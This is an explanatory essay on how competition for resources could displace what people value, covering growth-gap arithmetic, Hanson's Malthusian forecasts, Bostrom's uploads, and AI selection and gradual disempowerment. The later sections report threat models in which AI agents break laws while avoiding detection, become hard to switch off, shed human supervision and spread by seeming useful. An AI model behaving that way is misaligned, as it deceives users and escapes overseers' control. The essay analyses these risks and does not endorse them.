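# How fast competition for resources could displace what people value, and whether acting early can delay or prevent it

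## Being outcompeted, and the arithmetic of how long it takes

Competition for resources could eventually displace much of what people value. Some groups, whether families, firms, states or populations of intelligent machines, put nearly everything they have into getting more. Others spend part of what they have on things they want for their own sake, such as friendship, art, worship or rest. The worry is that if the growth-minded groups keep growing even slightly faster, they will end up with most of the world's resources, and friendship, art and the rest will survive only at the margins or not at all. Writers on the long-term future have discussed this since the 1990s. They disagree about whether it would happen at all, whether it would take decades or many thousands of years, and whether acting early could prevent it.

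Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the result an evolutionary future, meaning one in which competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical case is the spread of farming. An evolutionary future can be good or bad. Firms competing for customers under rules written for that purpose do not make a future evolutionary, and neither does a compromise that fully satisfies nobody, so long as the dominant actors could have bargained their way to it. A future is evolutionary only if the actors who were dominant before the process began could not have chosen its course. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he adds that he means choice beforehand and not approval afterwards, since whoever lives at the end of such a process will probably find the outcome reasonable.

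The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion", which does pass judgement. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda, described actors who repeatedly face a steep trade-off between pursuing what they ultimately want and adapting to the competition to gain wealth and power. An essay with the same main title (Dafoe, 2020) stressed that competition could eventually spread forms of life, including countries, companies and autonomous AI systems, that lock in bad values for an extremely long time. On Assadi's reading, value erosion means that competitive pressure permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. An evolutionary future could meet that standard without being worthless, if it fell far short of what was possible.

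The mechanism is familiar on a small scale. Dafoe (2022), in the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress. Zuckerberg planned to answer calls to break up Facebook by warning that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies. In this case, rivalry abroad is the reason for giving up some market competition, which is the value at stake. Dafoe also addresses the obvious objection that long-run trends have favoured humanity despite fierce economic and military competition. He replies that industrial machinery made human labour more productive, so states seeking wealth and power came to need educated and fairly free citizens. AI that replaces labour instead of complementing it could end that need. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that the good record depends on a condition that might not last. Dafoe's only claim about speed is that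 value erosion is gradual.

### Losing everything and losing ground

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) uses the name eudaemonic agents for those that remain conscious and pursue worthwhile activities for their own sake, even when this makes them less efficient. Rivals who care only about fitness could outcompete them in two senses. The rivals might gradually take over the eudaemonic agents' resources until those agents die out, as less efficient organisms usually do. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up an ever smaller fraction of the population and control an ever smaller fraction of its wealth.

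Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could keep their property forever. But he calls even the milder outcome, in which they do keep it, a disaster because of the wasted opportunity. He compares the fitness-maximizers to a ravaging fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter which eudaemonic agents would have put to more meaningful use. In a note he grants that strict property rights might confine the damage to resources the eudaemonic agents did not own at the start. They might even gain some new territory before faster colonizers took the rest.

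A group's share of resources can shrink while the amount it owns grows. Suppose a eudaemonic group's resources grow by 2% a year while its rivals' grow by 3%. After 690 years its share may have fallen from 99.9% to half, but it will be about a million times richer than when it started. Bostrom accepts that property-owning robots without feelings could be a net benefit if they enlarged the total enough to make up for the smaller eudaemonic fraction. So a falling share is a disaster only if the resources the rivals took were finite and would otherwise have gone to someone who made good use of them. That assumption seems reasonable for a universe with a limited stock of matter and energy, but it is less obviously right for an economy in which the fast growers create most of what they own.

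### The growth-gap formula

How long any of this takes depends mostly on one number. Let a fast-growing group hold resources A, let everyone else hold resources B, and let the two grow at constant rates a and b, compounding continuously. After t years

A(t) = A₀ · e^(at) and B(t) = B₀ · e^(bt).

The fast group's share is s = A/(A + B). Its odds, meaning the ratio of what it holds to what everyone else holds, are s/(1 − s) = A/B. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

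s/(1 − s) = (A₀/B₀) · e^((a − b)t).

The difference a − b is the growth gap, d. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln(s₀/(1 − s₀)) + d · t.

The log-odds of the share therefore climb in a straight line, by d every year, and the time from a share s₀ to a share s₁ is

T = [ln(s₁/(1 − s₁)) − ln(s₀/(1 − s₀))] / d.

The overall rate of growth doesn't affect how quickly one group overtakes another. From the same starting sizes, a group growing at 3% overtakes one growing at 2% as quickly as a group growing at 1% overtakes one that isn't growing.

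A group that starts with 0.1% of all resources has log-odds of about −6.9. A group with half has log-odds of zero, so the time to reach half is 6.9 divided by the gap.

| Share reached, from a start of 0.1% | Gap of 0.1% a year | Gap of 1% a year | Gap of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,300 years | 230 years | 23 years |
| 10% | 4,700 years | 470 years | 47 years |
| 50% | 6,900 years | 690 years | 69 years |
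| 90% | 9,100 years | 910 years | 91 years |
| 99% | 11,500 years | 1,150 years | 115 years |

(At the largest gap it matters a little how one quotes the rates. Groups that grow by 12% and 2% a year, compounding annually, take 74 years to reach the halfway mark and not 69.)

The starting share has little effect on how long this takes. At a gap of 1%, a group that begins with a millionth of all resources needs about 1,380 years, only twice as long as one that begins with a thousandth. A gap ten times smaller makes the wait ten times longer. Whether the threat belongs to this century or to the distant future therefore depends much more on d than on how many growth-minded groups exist today.

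For most of the period the fast group looks negligible. With a growth gap of 1%, its share of resources rises from 0.1% to 0.11% in the first decade. It reaches 2% in year 300 and about 3% in year 345, which is halfway to parity. The group needs 470 years to reach a tenth of all resources, but only 220 more to reach half. An observer looking at the share in year 300 might reasonably conclude that little was changing. The growth gap would have been a better warning from the start, but only if the observer had some reason to expect it to last, since many small groups grow fast for a while and then stop.

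### Where the assumptions fail

The formula holds if the gap stays constant, nobody switches groups, nobody seizes anyone else's resources and no shared limit stops growth. None of these conditions holds exactly, and some violations speed up displacement while others slow it.

The gap may not stay constant. Assadi points out that technology has lately changed too fast for selection to finish its work. Practices that help a group grow at one level of technology may not help at the next, so no set of practices has time for what biologists call a selective sweep, the takeover of a population by an advantageous variant. He expects selection to take hold again if technological change slows down or stops. When the gap varies, d · t in the formula becomes the sum of each year's gap, and a group that starts at 0.1% needs that sum to reach 6.9. A gap of plus 1% for one century and minus 1% for the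 next leaves the group's share where it started. The gap also tends to narrow when the slower side is a mixture, because its own fastest-growing members gradually come to dominate it.

A short burst of faster growth can still matter a great deal. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world GDP to about 15%, a gain of 2.9 in log-odds. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country that now has 15% to, say, 95%. The same gain in log-odds would actually take it to about 76%, though that would still be enough to dominate the world economy. Britain lost its lead as other countries industrialised, and its share fell back to a few per cent.

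Imitation of that kind breaks the assumption that nobody switches. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that pressure from a fitter group eventually forces the rest either to adopt its ways or to lose their resources to it. Adoption can be much quicker than growth. If 1% of the slower side's resources passes to the growth-minded way of life each year, that way of life holds half of all resources in under 70 years, however small the gap in growth rates. Transfers in the other direction can stop the fast group from taking over. If a fraction c of its resources passes each year to people who live like everyone else, its share levels off at 1 − c/d, where d is the gap in growth rates. With a gap of 1%, the share levels off at half if 0.5% passes each year, and never rises if 1% or more does.

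The Amish, who have very large families, are the usual example of a small group that becomes a large part of humanity if its growth is simply extrapolated. Assadi mentions the argument to Hear This Idea but is unsure of it, and he recommends a research note that disputes it. The extrapolation works only if enough of the children stay and go on to have large families. Bostrom makes a related point about eudaemonic agents, who keep their numbers only if at least as many agents adopt their way of life as leave it. He also thinks that eudaemonic powers who foresaw defeat might cut back on eudaemonic activities before they were overrun. In that case, much of the value would be lost while the fast group's share was still tiny, and the table would make the loss look much further away than it is.

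Force can shorten the process or halt it. Bostrom lists coups, a series of small assaults, and quieter methods such as influence over legislation, and he expects resources to flow on balance towards the more productive side. If a group could overpower everyone else once it held a tenth of all resources, a gap of 1% would leave the others 470 years instead of 690. But the slower side owns nearly everything at the start and could also use force. Strength also depends on more than wealth. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. Bostrom also imagines that in a general war over resources, eudaemonic agents could form alliances with other agents, so that some of them end up in the winning coalition and are secure from then on.

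Finally, exponential growth cannot continue forever. An economy that grew by 2% a year through the 6,900 years of the slowest case above would end up 10^60 times its present size, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Expanding into space would not remove the limit, because, as Bostrom observes, even colonization in every direction at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially. When the gap is small, then, growth probably reaches its limit long before the fast group takes over, and what happens next depends heavily on whether property is secure. If it is, shares stop changing once everything has an owner. If groups must instead keep competing for a fixed total, whatever the fast group gains the others lose, so their resources shrink in absolute terms as well as relative ones. If the gap persists, they shrink at a rate of s · d a year, which at a gap of 1% means 0.5%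 when the fast group holds half and nearly 1% towards the end.

Ecologists call this last case the competitive exclusion principle and associate it with Hardin (1960), *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*. Armstrong and McGehee (1980), in *Competitive Exclusion*, trace the mathematics to a model Vito Volterra published in 1928, which suggested that two or more species cannot coexist indefinitely if the same resource limits them all. They also report heated debate over the principle, so it is a poor basis for confident predictions about people or machines.

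Nearly every disagreement on the subject comes down to the growth gap, d. People disagree about how large it is and whether it would persist through new technology, imitation and the approach of physical limits. Bostrom warns that the long run may be quite short where minds can reproduce by copying. People also disagree about whether good values must slow a group's growth at all. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith worries that power wins competitions and power is not the same as goodness. His example of the hardest problem is "locust-like" value systems, which care only about growing and consuming as fast as possible. Others think that a patient group with good values could save and expand just as hard as a locust-like one. If there is a gap, another question is whether anyone can close it by agreement, law or force while the fast group is still small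 enough to restrain.

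## The view that competition wins in the end, over centuries or longer

The economist Robin Hanson expects competition to win in the end, though not soon. He made the case in 2009 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. *Limits To Growth* argues that physics must eventually slow the economy until population can outgrow it. *This is the Dream Time* argues that modern wealth lets people live in ways that selection would otherwise remove, and that their distant descendants will lose this freedom. Together the posts imply a return to the Malthusian condition, in which population has grown until average income is close to subsistence. Hanson thinks humans lived that way until about 1800.

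### The physical limit

An economy that grows by 2% a year for 10,000 years ends up about 10^86 times its original size. Hanson estimates that there are about 10^70 atoms within a million light years of Earth, most of them in our own galaxy. Many of these would be out of reach, since nothing that leaves Earth now could travel more than 10,000 light years in that time. Starting from roughly ten billion people, each atom would have to support 10^26 people at today's average standard of living, or one person living 10^26 times better. Hanson's own example assumes faster growth, with the world economy doubling every fifteen years (about 4.7% a year), which gives a factor of 10^200 and 10^140 people per atom.

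| Growth a year | Growth factor after 10,000 years | Atoms per person, at today's living standard | Years until output has grown 10^70-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (doubling every century) | 10^30 | 10^30 | 23,000 |
| 1% | 10^43 | 10^17 | 16,000 |
| 2% | 10^86 | 10^−26 | 8,100 |
| 4.7% (doubling every 15 years) | 10^200 | 10^−140 | 3,500 |

How soon growth reaches the limit depends heavily on its rate. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years looks impossible, but an economy that doubled only once a century would still have 10^30 atoms for each person at the end, or about 20 tonnes if the atoms are carbon. The number of atoms therefore doesn't rule out slow growth over that period. To rule out slow growth as well, Hanson extends the period to a million years. An economy that doubled every century would then grow by a factor of 10^3010, which no plausible change to the physics would allow.

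Bryan Caplan, another economist, objected on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter. If people accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, he saw no reason why growth of 1% or even 10% could not continue forever inside simulations. Hanson replied with the example of someone at subsistence whose well-being rises with the square root of income, so that a hundredfold rise makes them ten times better off. For this person, a living standard 10^140 times subsistence is worth 10^70 times as much as subsistence. They would turn down a guarantee of today's average income, which Hanson puts at twenty times subsistence, for a chance at the higher standard that paid off only if 69 ten-sided dice all came up 1. Hanson doesn't believe that any experience is that good for creatures like us. Caplan then imagined a universe with one inhabitant and a machine that made him a god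 in his own virtual world, and asked why his living standard was not infinite. Hanson asked in reply whether this man would give up half his income for an arbitrarily small chance of using the machine.

This seems right about human beings, but Hanson concedes that someone might design creatures who really could value things that much. The argument also assumes that a region of space has finitely many distinguishable states. *This Can't Go On*, a later essay that builds on Hanson's calculation, quotes a comment on the 2009 post in which the philosopher Toby Ord noted that this is only a conjecture, although most people who know of it think it is probably true. Even if it is true, nobody has shown how high the bound is or how fast it rises with volume. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that a cap on the number of states does not cap what each is worth to somebody. A follow-up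 to the essay on the blog Cold Takes grants that 2% growth remains possible in theory, but asks what reason anyone has to expect it. The argument therefore puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who thinks fast growth will last, but it does not quite prove them wrong.

### How slow growth would bring back subsistence

Average income has risen in modern times because output has grown faster than population. Hanson compares the growth that physics allows with the growth that a population could manage if it tried. In his blog post *Future Fertility*, he argues that if people stay free to choose how many children they have, and pay roughly what children really cost, a substantial fraction will eventually have an inclination, passed on through genes or culture, to double their numbers at least every century. Once output doubles less often than that, average income falls until people can't afford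 more children.

Average income could fall to subsistence fairly quickly on the timescale of this argument. Suppose economic growth stops when average income is twenty times subsistence. If the whole population then doubled every century, average income would reach subsistence in about 430 years. If only one person in a thousand belonged to a group that doubled every century, and the rest of the population stayed the same size, it would take about 1,400 years.

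One objection is that people in rich countries now have few children, and population growth has slowed as countries have become richer. Bostrom replies that human wishes about family size are not in evolutionary equilibrium. In equilibrium, selection has already removed any wish that leaves fewer descendants than some available alternative. A couple who could afford to raise six children but want two are far from that equilibrium. For most of the past, a desire for sex and some tenderness towards infants were enough to produce large families, so there was little selection for wanting many children as such. Reliable contraception separated sex from having children only a few generations ago.

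Hanson draws the same lesson from fertility. A young woman may conclude from introspection that she doesn't want children, then find a decade later that she very much does. He thinks humanity is no better at predicting its future fertility this way. Some groups with very large families already grow much faster than their neighbours. Hanson has little confidence in any particular group, but he is confident that selection will favour some such group over a thousand to a million years.

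### The dream time

Hanson takes the name "dream time" from Aboriginal Australian belief. He expects most of our distant descendants to live near subsistence in slowly changing, widely scattered societies, somewhat as ancient foragers did. Foragers believed many false things, but their behaviour was usually well adapted to their world, and he expects the same of these descendants. He sees the present as a short exception, in which people can act on beliefs and values that reduce the number of their descendants and still live long and comfortable lives.

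Wealth is a large part of the explanation, since it lets people survive mistakes that would once have been fatal. Hanson adds several other causes. Knowledge is growing so fast that people hesitate to dismiss anything as a delusion. Humans also evolved to spend more on leisure, medicine, charity and displays of loyalty when times were good, because allies and reputation were among the few investments that would last until times were bad. By our ancestors' standards, times have been very good for the whole modern era. Modern people also spend much of the day among stories, music and advertisements made by specialists far more skilled than any ancient storyteller. He expects our descendants to think we were foolish to have small families and to spend money on medicine that doesn't make us healthier and education that doesn't make us more productive.

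One can accept this forecast without accepting the word "delusion". A woman who has one child and spends the rest of her income on music may know exactly what she is giving up and not care. Much of what Hanson counts as maladaptive is what Bostrom's eudaemonic agents would want to protect, and strong selection would eliminate it whether or not it rested on a mistake.

The writers who expect subsistence to return also disagree about how bad it would be. Hanson thinks people in such a world will be basically happy. Assadi follows Hanson in suggesting that the modern era may be a brief interlude between two Malthusian periods, but worries that people struggling to survive would have little surplus for pursuing what they value. Both could be right, because a happy population could still have given up most of what people care about now.

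Average income can also fall without any loss to those who own most of the wealth. If property is secure, families that stay small keep what they have, while a growing number of poor people share the rest. Most people would then be poor, but most resources could still go to friendship, art and whatever else the owners value. A return to Malthusian conditions would displace these things almost entirely only if the owners' heirs multiplied or the owners lost their property to more numerous or more productive rivals.

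### Selection interrupted by new technology

Selection acts on laws, firms, armies and customs as well as family size, yet the modern world seems full of practices that selection should be making less common. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more tightly than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. These restrictions presumably reduce output and worsen health. He adds that some constitutions and many features of the world's religions have lasted a long time without any obvious competitive advantage.

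Assadi thinks this shows only that technology keeps changing before selection can catch up, not that competition has lost its force. He cites the complaint that generals always fight the last war, which makes sense only if the next war will be very different.

The growth-gap formula gives a rough estimate of how long selection takes. A practice that starts with 0.1% of all resources and has an advantage of 0.5% a year takes about 1,400 years to reach half. The industrial era is roughly 250 years old, so a practice would have needed an advantage of about 2.8% a year to grow that much within it. Over 10,000 years of farming, 0.07% a year would have been enough. Rapid change interrupts the slow effect of small advantages, which are the ones most likely to gradually eliminate a habit that puts its holders at only a slight disadvantage. But new technology can also create very large growth gaps,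 so rapid change doesn't protect everyone.

Hanson also expects discovery to run into diminishing returns, until most of what is worth knowing is widely known. If he is right, the protections that come from wealth and from change would end at about the same time, because output would no longer grow faster than population and no new technology would alter what is advantageous. Assadi suggests that one set of practices could then stay dominant indefinitely.

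The physical argument sets only a latest time for the end of growth, and energy use is one reason to expect growth to end much earlier. If energy use grows 2.3% a year, it rises tenfold every century. From today's level of about 18 terawatts, in about 400 years it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and in about 1,300 years the Sun's entire output. This isn't a firm limit on the economy, because people might go on creating value without using more energy, but it suggests that growth at familiar rates could last for centuries rather than tens of thousands of years. If growth ended in 400 years, and a group that then made up a thousandth of the population went on doubling every century, average income would fall to subsistence roughly 1,800 years from now. Technological stagnation would bring that date closer. Hanson has since suggested, in *Staying Like Foragers*, that civilisations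 built by the descendants of groups like today's Amish and Haredim are likely to replace ours, which could happen before growth reaches any physical limit.

### Culture, photons and history

On his blog, Unenumerated, Nick Szabo responded to Hanson with two ways the Malthusian condition might be delayed. One is that even if genes slowly adapt to contraception and wealth, culture may change faster and keep overcoming each adaptation. Szabo mentions two rebuttals himself. Units of culture also compete for survival, so they may face Malthusian limits of their own, and future computerised minds might reproduce very quickly and evolve as fast as culture does. The first rebuttal seems strong because Hanson's argument never relied on genes alone, and a religion that encourages large families and keeps those children as members is enough. The second would also shorten the timetable, since every figure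 above assumes that a population takes decades or longer to double.

Szabo also suggests that Hanson counts the wrong thing, because atoms may be a wasteful way to store information. Photons come in a vast range of frequencies, and Szabo thinks a single photon might hold at least 10^30 bits. If engineers could convert all the protons and neutrons in the Sun into light, the result could store about 10^97 bits, compared with the roughly 10^57 atoms that Hanson counts in the whole solar system. Nobody knows how to break up a proton, and it may be impossible. If it worked and gave civilisation 10^40 times as much room, growth of 2% a year would fill that room in about 4,650 years. The speed at which anyone could use the stored information is also limited, because a kilogram of matter converted into energy can perform at most 10^50 operations a second. Szabo accepts that growth would eventually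 reach Malthusian limits, as long as Darwinian competition in reproduction continues.

The historian Bret Devereaux argues in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a post on his blog ACOUP, that Malthus's logic is valid but his premises have been wrong. If population grows exponentially, resources grow only linearly and nothing else happens for long enough, general poverty must follow. But Malthus was writing in Britain when death rates were falling and birth rates had not yet followed, and he mistook a phase that each society has gone through only once for a permanent condition. World population should peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many people.

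Devereaux also doesn't think that farming societies spent their history at the limit of how many people they could feed. By his rough chronology, the earliest beginnings of agriculture date back perhaps 20,000 years, and farming reached Britain only about 6,500 years ago. World population rose more or less continuously from then on. New techniques, trade, mills and draught animals kept creating spare capacity, and populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or another invention usually arrived before they had used it up. He concludes that the Malthusian long run is so long that it hardly matters on the scale of states and economic systems, which he measures in centuries.

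This is a good argument against using Malthus to explain the Roman economy, and a reason not to assume that a bound on growth is close. It is less effective against Hanson, who asks which birth rates selection will favour rather than extrapolating from those of any particular period. A population peak this century is compatible with a later rise led by the minority who still want large families. In Devereaux's account, people stayed below the ceiling mostly because production kept improving, and Hanson claims that such improvements must run out. Both could be right if Devereaux is describing the centuries in which spare capacity keeps appearing and Hanson the period after it stops.

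Devereaux also points out that two societies can both be at the Malthusian ceiling and yet offer very different lives. In one, a peasant eats 3,000 calories a day in a house with a tiled roof, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, while in the other a peasant eats the same amount in a mud hut with no pottery. So a return to subsistence need not destroy everything pleasant in life. But these comforts are safe only as long as giving them up would not let people raise more children. Where land is the bottleneck, as it was for Roman farmers, making fewer pots does not produce much more grain. In a future where every comfort and every additional person drew on the same limited stock of energy and matter, giving up comforts would directly free resources for more people, and selection would favour those who did so.

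### Deliberate limits on births

A reader of the "dream time" post objected that Hanson had assumed everyone would remain free to reproduce. The reader thought authorities would more likely restrict reproduction wherever it caused trouble, especially for themselves. Some parts of the universe might be crowded and poor, while others held creatures that had no urge to multiply or whose numbers someone else limited.

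Hanson had already partly allowed for this. He forecasts that incomes will fall to near subsistence "unless strong central controls prevent it", and he accepts that individual nations or regions may limit births by force for a time. The disagreement is about whether a patchwork of local limits could last. If limits held for 99.9% of people and the rest doubled every century, the rest would be half the population after about 1,000 years. Enforcement also selects for people who are good at avoiding it. But a group can't keep doubling without resources, and if its neighbours own nearly everything and can defend it, the group will become poor long before it becomes a majority. Local limits could therefore work where holding territory is much easier than taking it. Elsewhere, regions with limits would also have to restrain their neighbours for as long as anyone wanted to multiply.

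### Waiting or preparing

If Hanson is right, the threat is real, but no one alive today will live to see the outcome. Such a long timescale could be a reason to wait. Any institution that people set up now would have to survive for a thousand years or more before it was most needed, and few institutions have lasted that long. Later generations will know far more about where the physical limits lie and which groups are gaining ground. Other dangers may also deserve the effort first.

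The case for preparing starts from Hanson's own description of the present, in which people have a large surplus and many want things other than growth. As selection resumes, it should reduce both the number of people who want restraint and the surplus that could support it. If people wait for proof, the decision may fall to descendants who are poorer and see nothing wrong. But this favours acting early only if what people do now could last until it is needed, or could change what happens before then.

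Hanson says that a few coordination choices made during the dream time could permanently change the options open to our descendants, for better or worse, but he gives no sign of expecting anyone to stop selection from returning. His essay ends by suggesting that future writers may set tragedies in our time, about people who foresaw the slow, stable ages to come and tried passionately but failed to prevent them. Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, he admitted that he had not thought much about how hard and painful the return to adaptive behaviour might be. Even if people can't prevent that return, they have a reason to prepare for it, because they might make it less painful.

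## The view that takeover could come within decades

If minds ever run as software, their population could double as fast as they could copy themselves and find computers to run on. Competition might then displace what people value within decades, or even years, rather than over the millennia in Hanson's timetable.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagines this happening to uploads, which are software emulations of particular human brains. To make one, technicians would freeze and slice a brain, scan the slices, and run a model of its neurons and their connections on a computer. In his scenario, some people upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers later learn to isolate the modules for single abilities, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different minds.

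An upload that needs to do its accounts can then rent an arithmetic module instead of keeping up its own skills. It can rent another module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to scan its goals and manage its affairs. Over time, more efficient rivals outcompete uploads that insist on doing these things themselves. The result could be a rich society full of intricate structures, some far cleverer than any person, in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom objects to this because no one would be there to benefit from the wealth, not because the minds would run on silicon.

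Bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind might be the most efficient, for example if a language module worked well only with an arithmetic module tailored to it. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no good reason to assume it. No one knows whether a network of rented modules would lack consciousness or have it in some unfamiliar form.

In Bostrom's other scenario, workers stay conscious but have almost nothing to enjoy. Humour, love, sport and art were adaptive for our ancestors, but the fittest agents in a future economy might be those that work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Animals and people also prove their qualities through displays that use up time or resources, but Bostrom is sceptical of the hope that wit or music would survive for this reason. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not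 need. Auditors who could inspect a mind directly might also provide equally reliable evidence with fewer resources, just as lenders already rely on bank statements more than on expensive watches. He argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that these scenarios won't happen, though he doesn't claim that either will.

### Counting in doublings

Bostrom warns that the "long run" may be quite short because uploads could multiply so fast. A copy needs no pregnancy, childhood or schooling. He thinks an upload population could double in days or less, far faster than an economy could grow to support it, so the Malthusian condition might return almost at once.

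Section one's log-odds formula used a fixed gap in percentage points a year. When the whole economy speeds up, a fixed proportional advantage is more natural. Suppose one type of agent grows 10% faster than everyone else, which means 1.1% a year when the rest grow at 1%, or 11% when they grow at 10%. Each time the rest double, the log-odds of that type's share rise by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.069. Going from a share of 0.1% to half takes a rise of 6.9, or about 100 doublings.

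| Growth advantage | Doublings needed to go from 0.1% to half | If the rest double every 20 years | If they double every year | If they double every month | How much the rest grow meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% faster | 1,000 | 20,000 years | 1,000 years | 83 years | 10^300-fold |
| 10% faster | 100 | 2,000 years | 100 years | 8 years | 10^30-fold |
| 50% faster | 20 | 400 years | 20 years | 20 months | a million-fold |
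| Twice as fast | 10 | 200 years | 10 years | 10 months | a thousand-fold |

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society run by uploads, which he calls ems, with an economy that doubles roughly every month. Competition there fills the workforce with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people, and humans who haven't uploaded are too slow to compete. So Hanson can be cited for a slow timetable or a fast one, depending on whether minds remain biological.

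The eight-year figure is doubtful because it requires the economy to grow 10^30-fold, as the last column of the table shows. If energy use rose in proportion to economic output, the economy would need all of the Sun's energy after about 44 doublings. By then, a type that grew 10% faster would have a share of only about 2%. Better efficiency could raise this limit, but hardly enough to allow a 10^30-fold increase. Through faster growth alone, a tiny group could take over within years only if its growth advantage were large, perhaps 50% rather than 10%.

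Selection among uploads would not depend on growth, though, because anyone who owns a computer can delete one upload and load another. If every owner did so, a slightly more productive type of upload could replace the whole workforce in a day. The same few people might still own the computers and live well, while most of the minds in existence led drab lives.

### Selection among AI systems

Uploads may never exist, but similar reasoning applies to AI systems that don't copy any brain. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Selection acts wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three conditions, since developers build many different systems, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

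He expects this process to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they will generally do better. An agent built into a firm's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it tends to last longer. People also gradually stop checking the agents' work. After a year without errors, supervision looks like a waste of money, and companies that keep paying for it fall behind those that don't.

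Hendrycks assumes that many AI systems will compete, with little coordination between the companies and states that use them. He gives no date for a takeover. His argument depends on the number of generations rather than years, and he thinks several AI generations could pass in a few minutes and millions or billions in a human lifetime.

Counting generations probably overstates the speed of change. A new generation changes the population only if something sorts the successful variants from the others, and a firm might need months to learn whether an unscrupulous agent still earns more after lawsuits and lost customers. Developers can also select with foresight, as dog breeders did in producing animals much friendlier than wolves. But people can select only for what they can observe. Hendrycks worries that an AI system could spread just as well by appearing useful as by being useful, and the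 problem would be hard to correct if the system knew more than its users.

### Handing over control bit by bit

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route that doesn't require AI systems to seek power. Like Dafoe, it argues that states serve people tolerably well largely because states need people, and it extends the point to economies and cultures. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work instead, people lose the wages that let them influence what the economy produces.

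Firms that insist on close human supervision would fall behind those that don't. The pressure to automate can begin before AI is good enough to do a job, because people who expect to be replaced have less reason to train, and their employers have less reason to train them. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more attractive.

States now depend on citizens for taxes, and on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. A government that was funded by AI profits and used machines to keep order would have less need to satisfy anyone, much as some oil-rich states depend little on their citizens. Culture might lose a similar safeguard. Ideologies that ruined their followers have usually declined with them, but one that AI systems could keep spreading might survive.

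Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one of these institutions to protect people from another may only shift the problem between them. If the state taxes AI to support people who can no longer earn a living, it also gains power over them at a time when it needs them less. Companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence the state and public opinion.

In the milder form of this loss, people might keep getting richer while a growing part of the economy served purposes unrelated to them. This resembles Bostrom's case of eudaemonic agents who survive with a shrinking share. In the more severe form, AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could no longer afford necessities.

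Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will eventually outperform people in almost every role through steady improvement, without a sudden jump. They don't say when, though they note that societies have sometimes changed radically within a few years. They also quote a forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can. Critch puts the chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction at 50%. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying in the following decade. The forecast is one person's judgement, and the mechanism itself doesn't imply those dates.

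The mechanism could still work quickly, because organisations can switch to AI. If AI took over a tenth of people's remaining work each year, half of the original work would be gone in about seven years and 90% in a little over twenty. Early statistics might be reassuring, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse only later, before it is complete.

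Switching could also stall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. The objection seems fair, because falling wages, political unrest or a financial crash could cut off the investment that automation depends on. But if companies and states faced the same incentives afterwards, an interruption would only delay disempowerment.

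### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers a version of the threat in which countries are the competitors. His *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. Davidson describes his conclusions as tentative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

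One of his arguments relies on superexponential growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate rises over time. A country today can't simply use its output to make more workers, but after AGI it could build computers and robots to do the work. These would produce more output, which would be used to build still more computers and robots. Bigger economies would then grow faster, so a small initial lead would widen.

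A simple example is an economy whose output grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date at which the formula would give infinite output. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If a second country follows the same path one year later, its output is proportional to 1/(T − t + 1), and the ratio between them is

leader/follower = (T − t + 1)/(T − t) = 1 + 1/(T − t).

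Five years before T, a one-year lead makes the leader 1.2 times as large as the follower. One year before T the ratio is 2, and a tenth of a year before T it is 11, which gives the leader 92% of their combined output. Under steady exponential growth the ratio stays constant, so at 3% a year a one-year lead always makes the leader about 3% larger.

No real economy can reach infinite output, so growth must slow before T. How far the leader gets ahead depends on how fast both economies are growing by then. In Davidson's example, the leader starts with 50% more output than its rival. At today's growth of about 3% a year, the rival is about 14 years behind. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, and the leader's output is 128 times its rival's.

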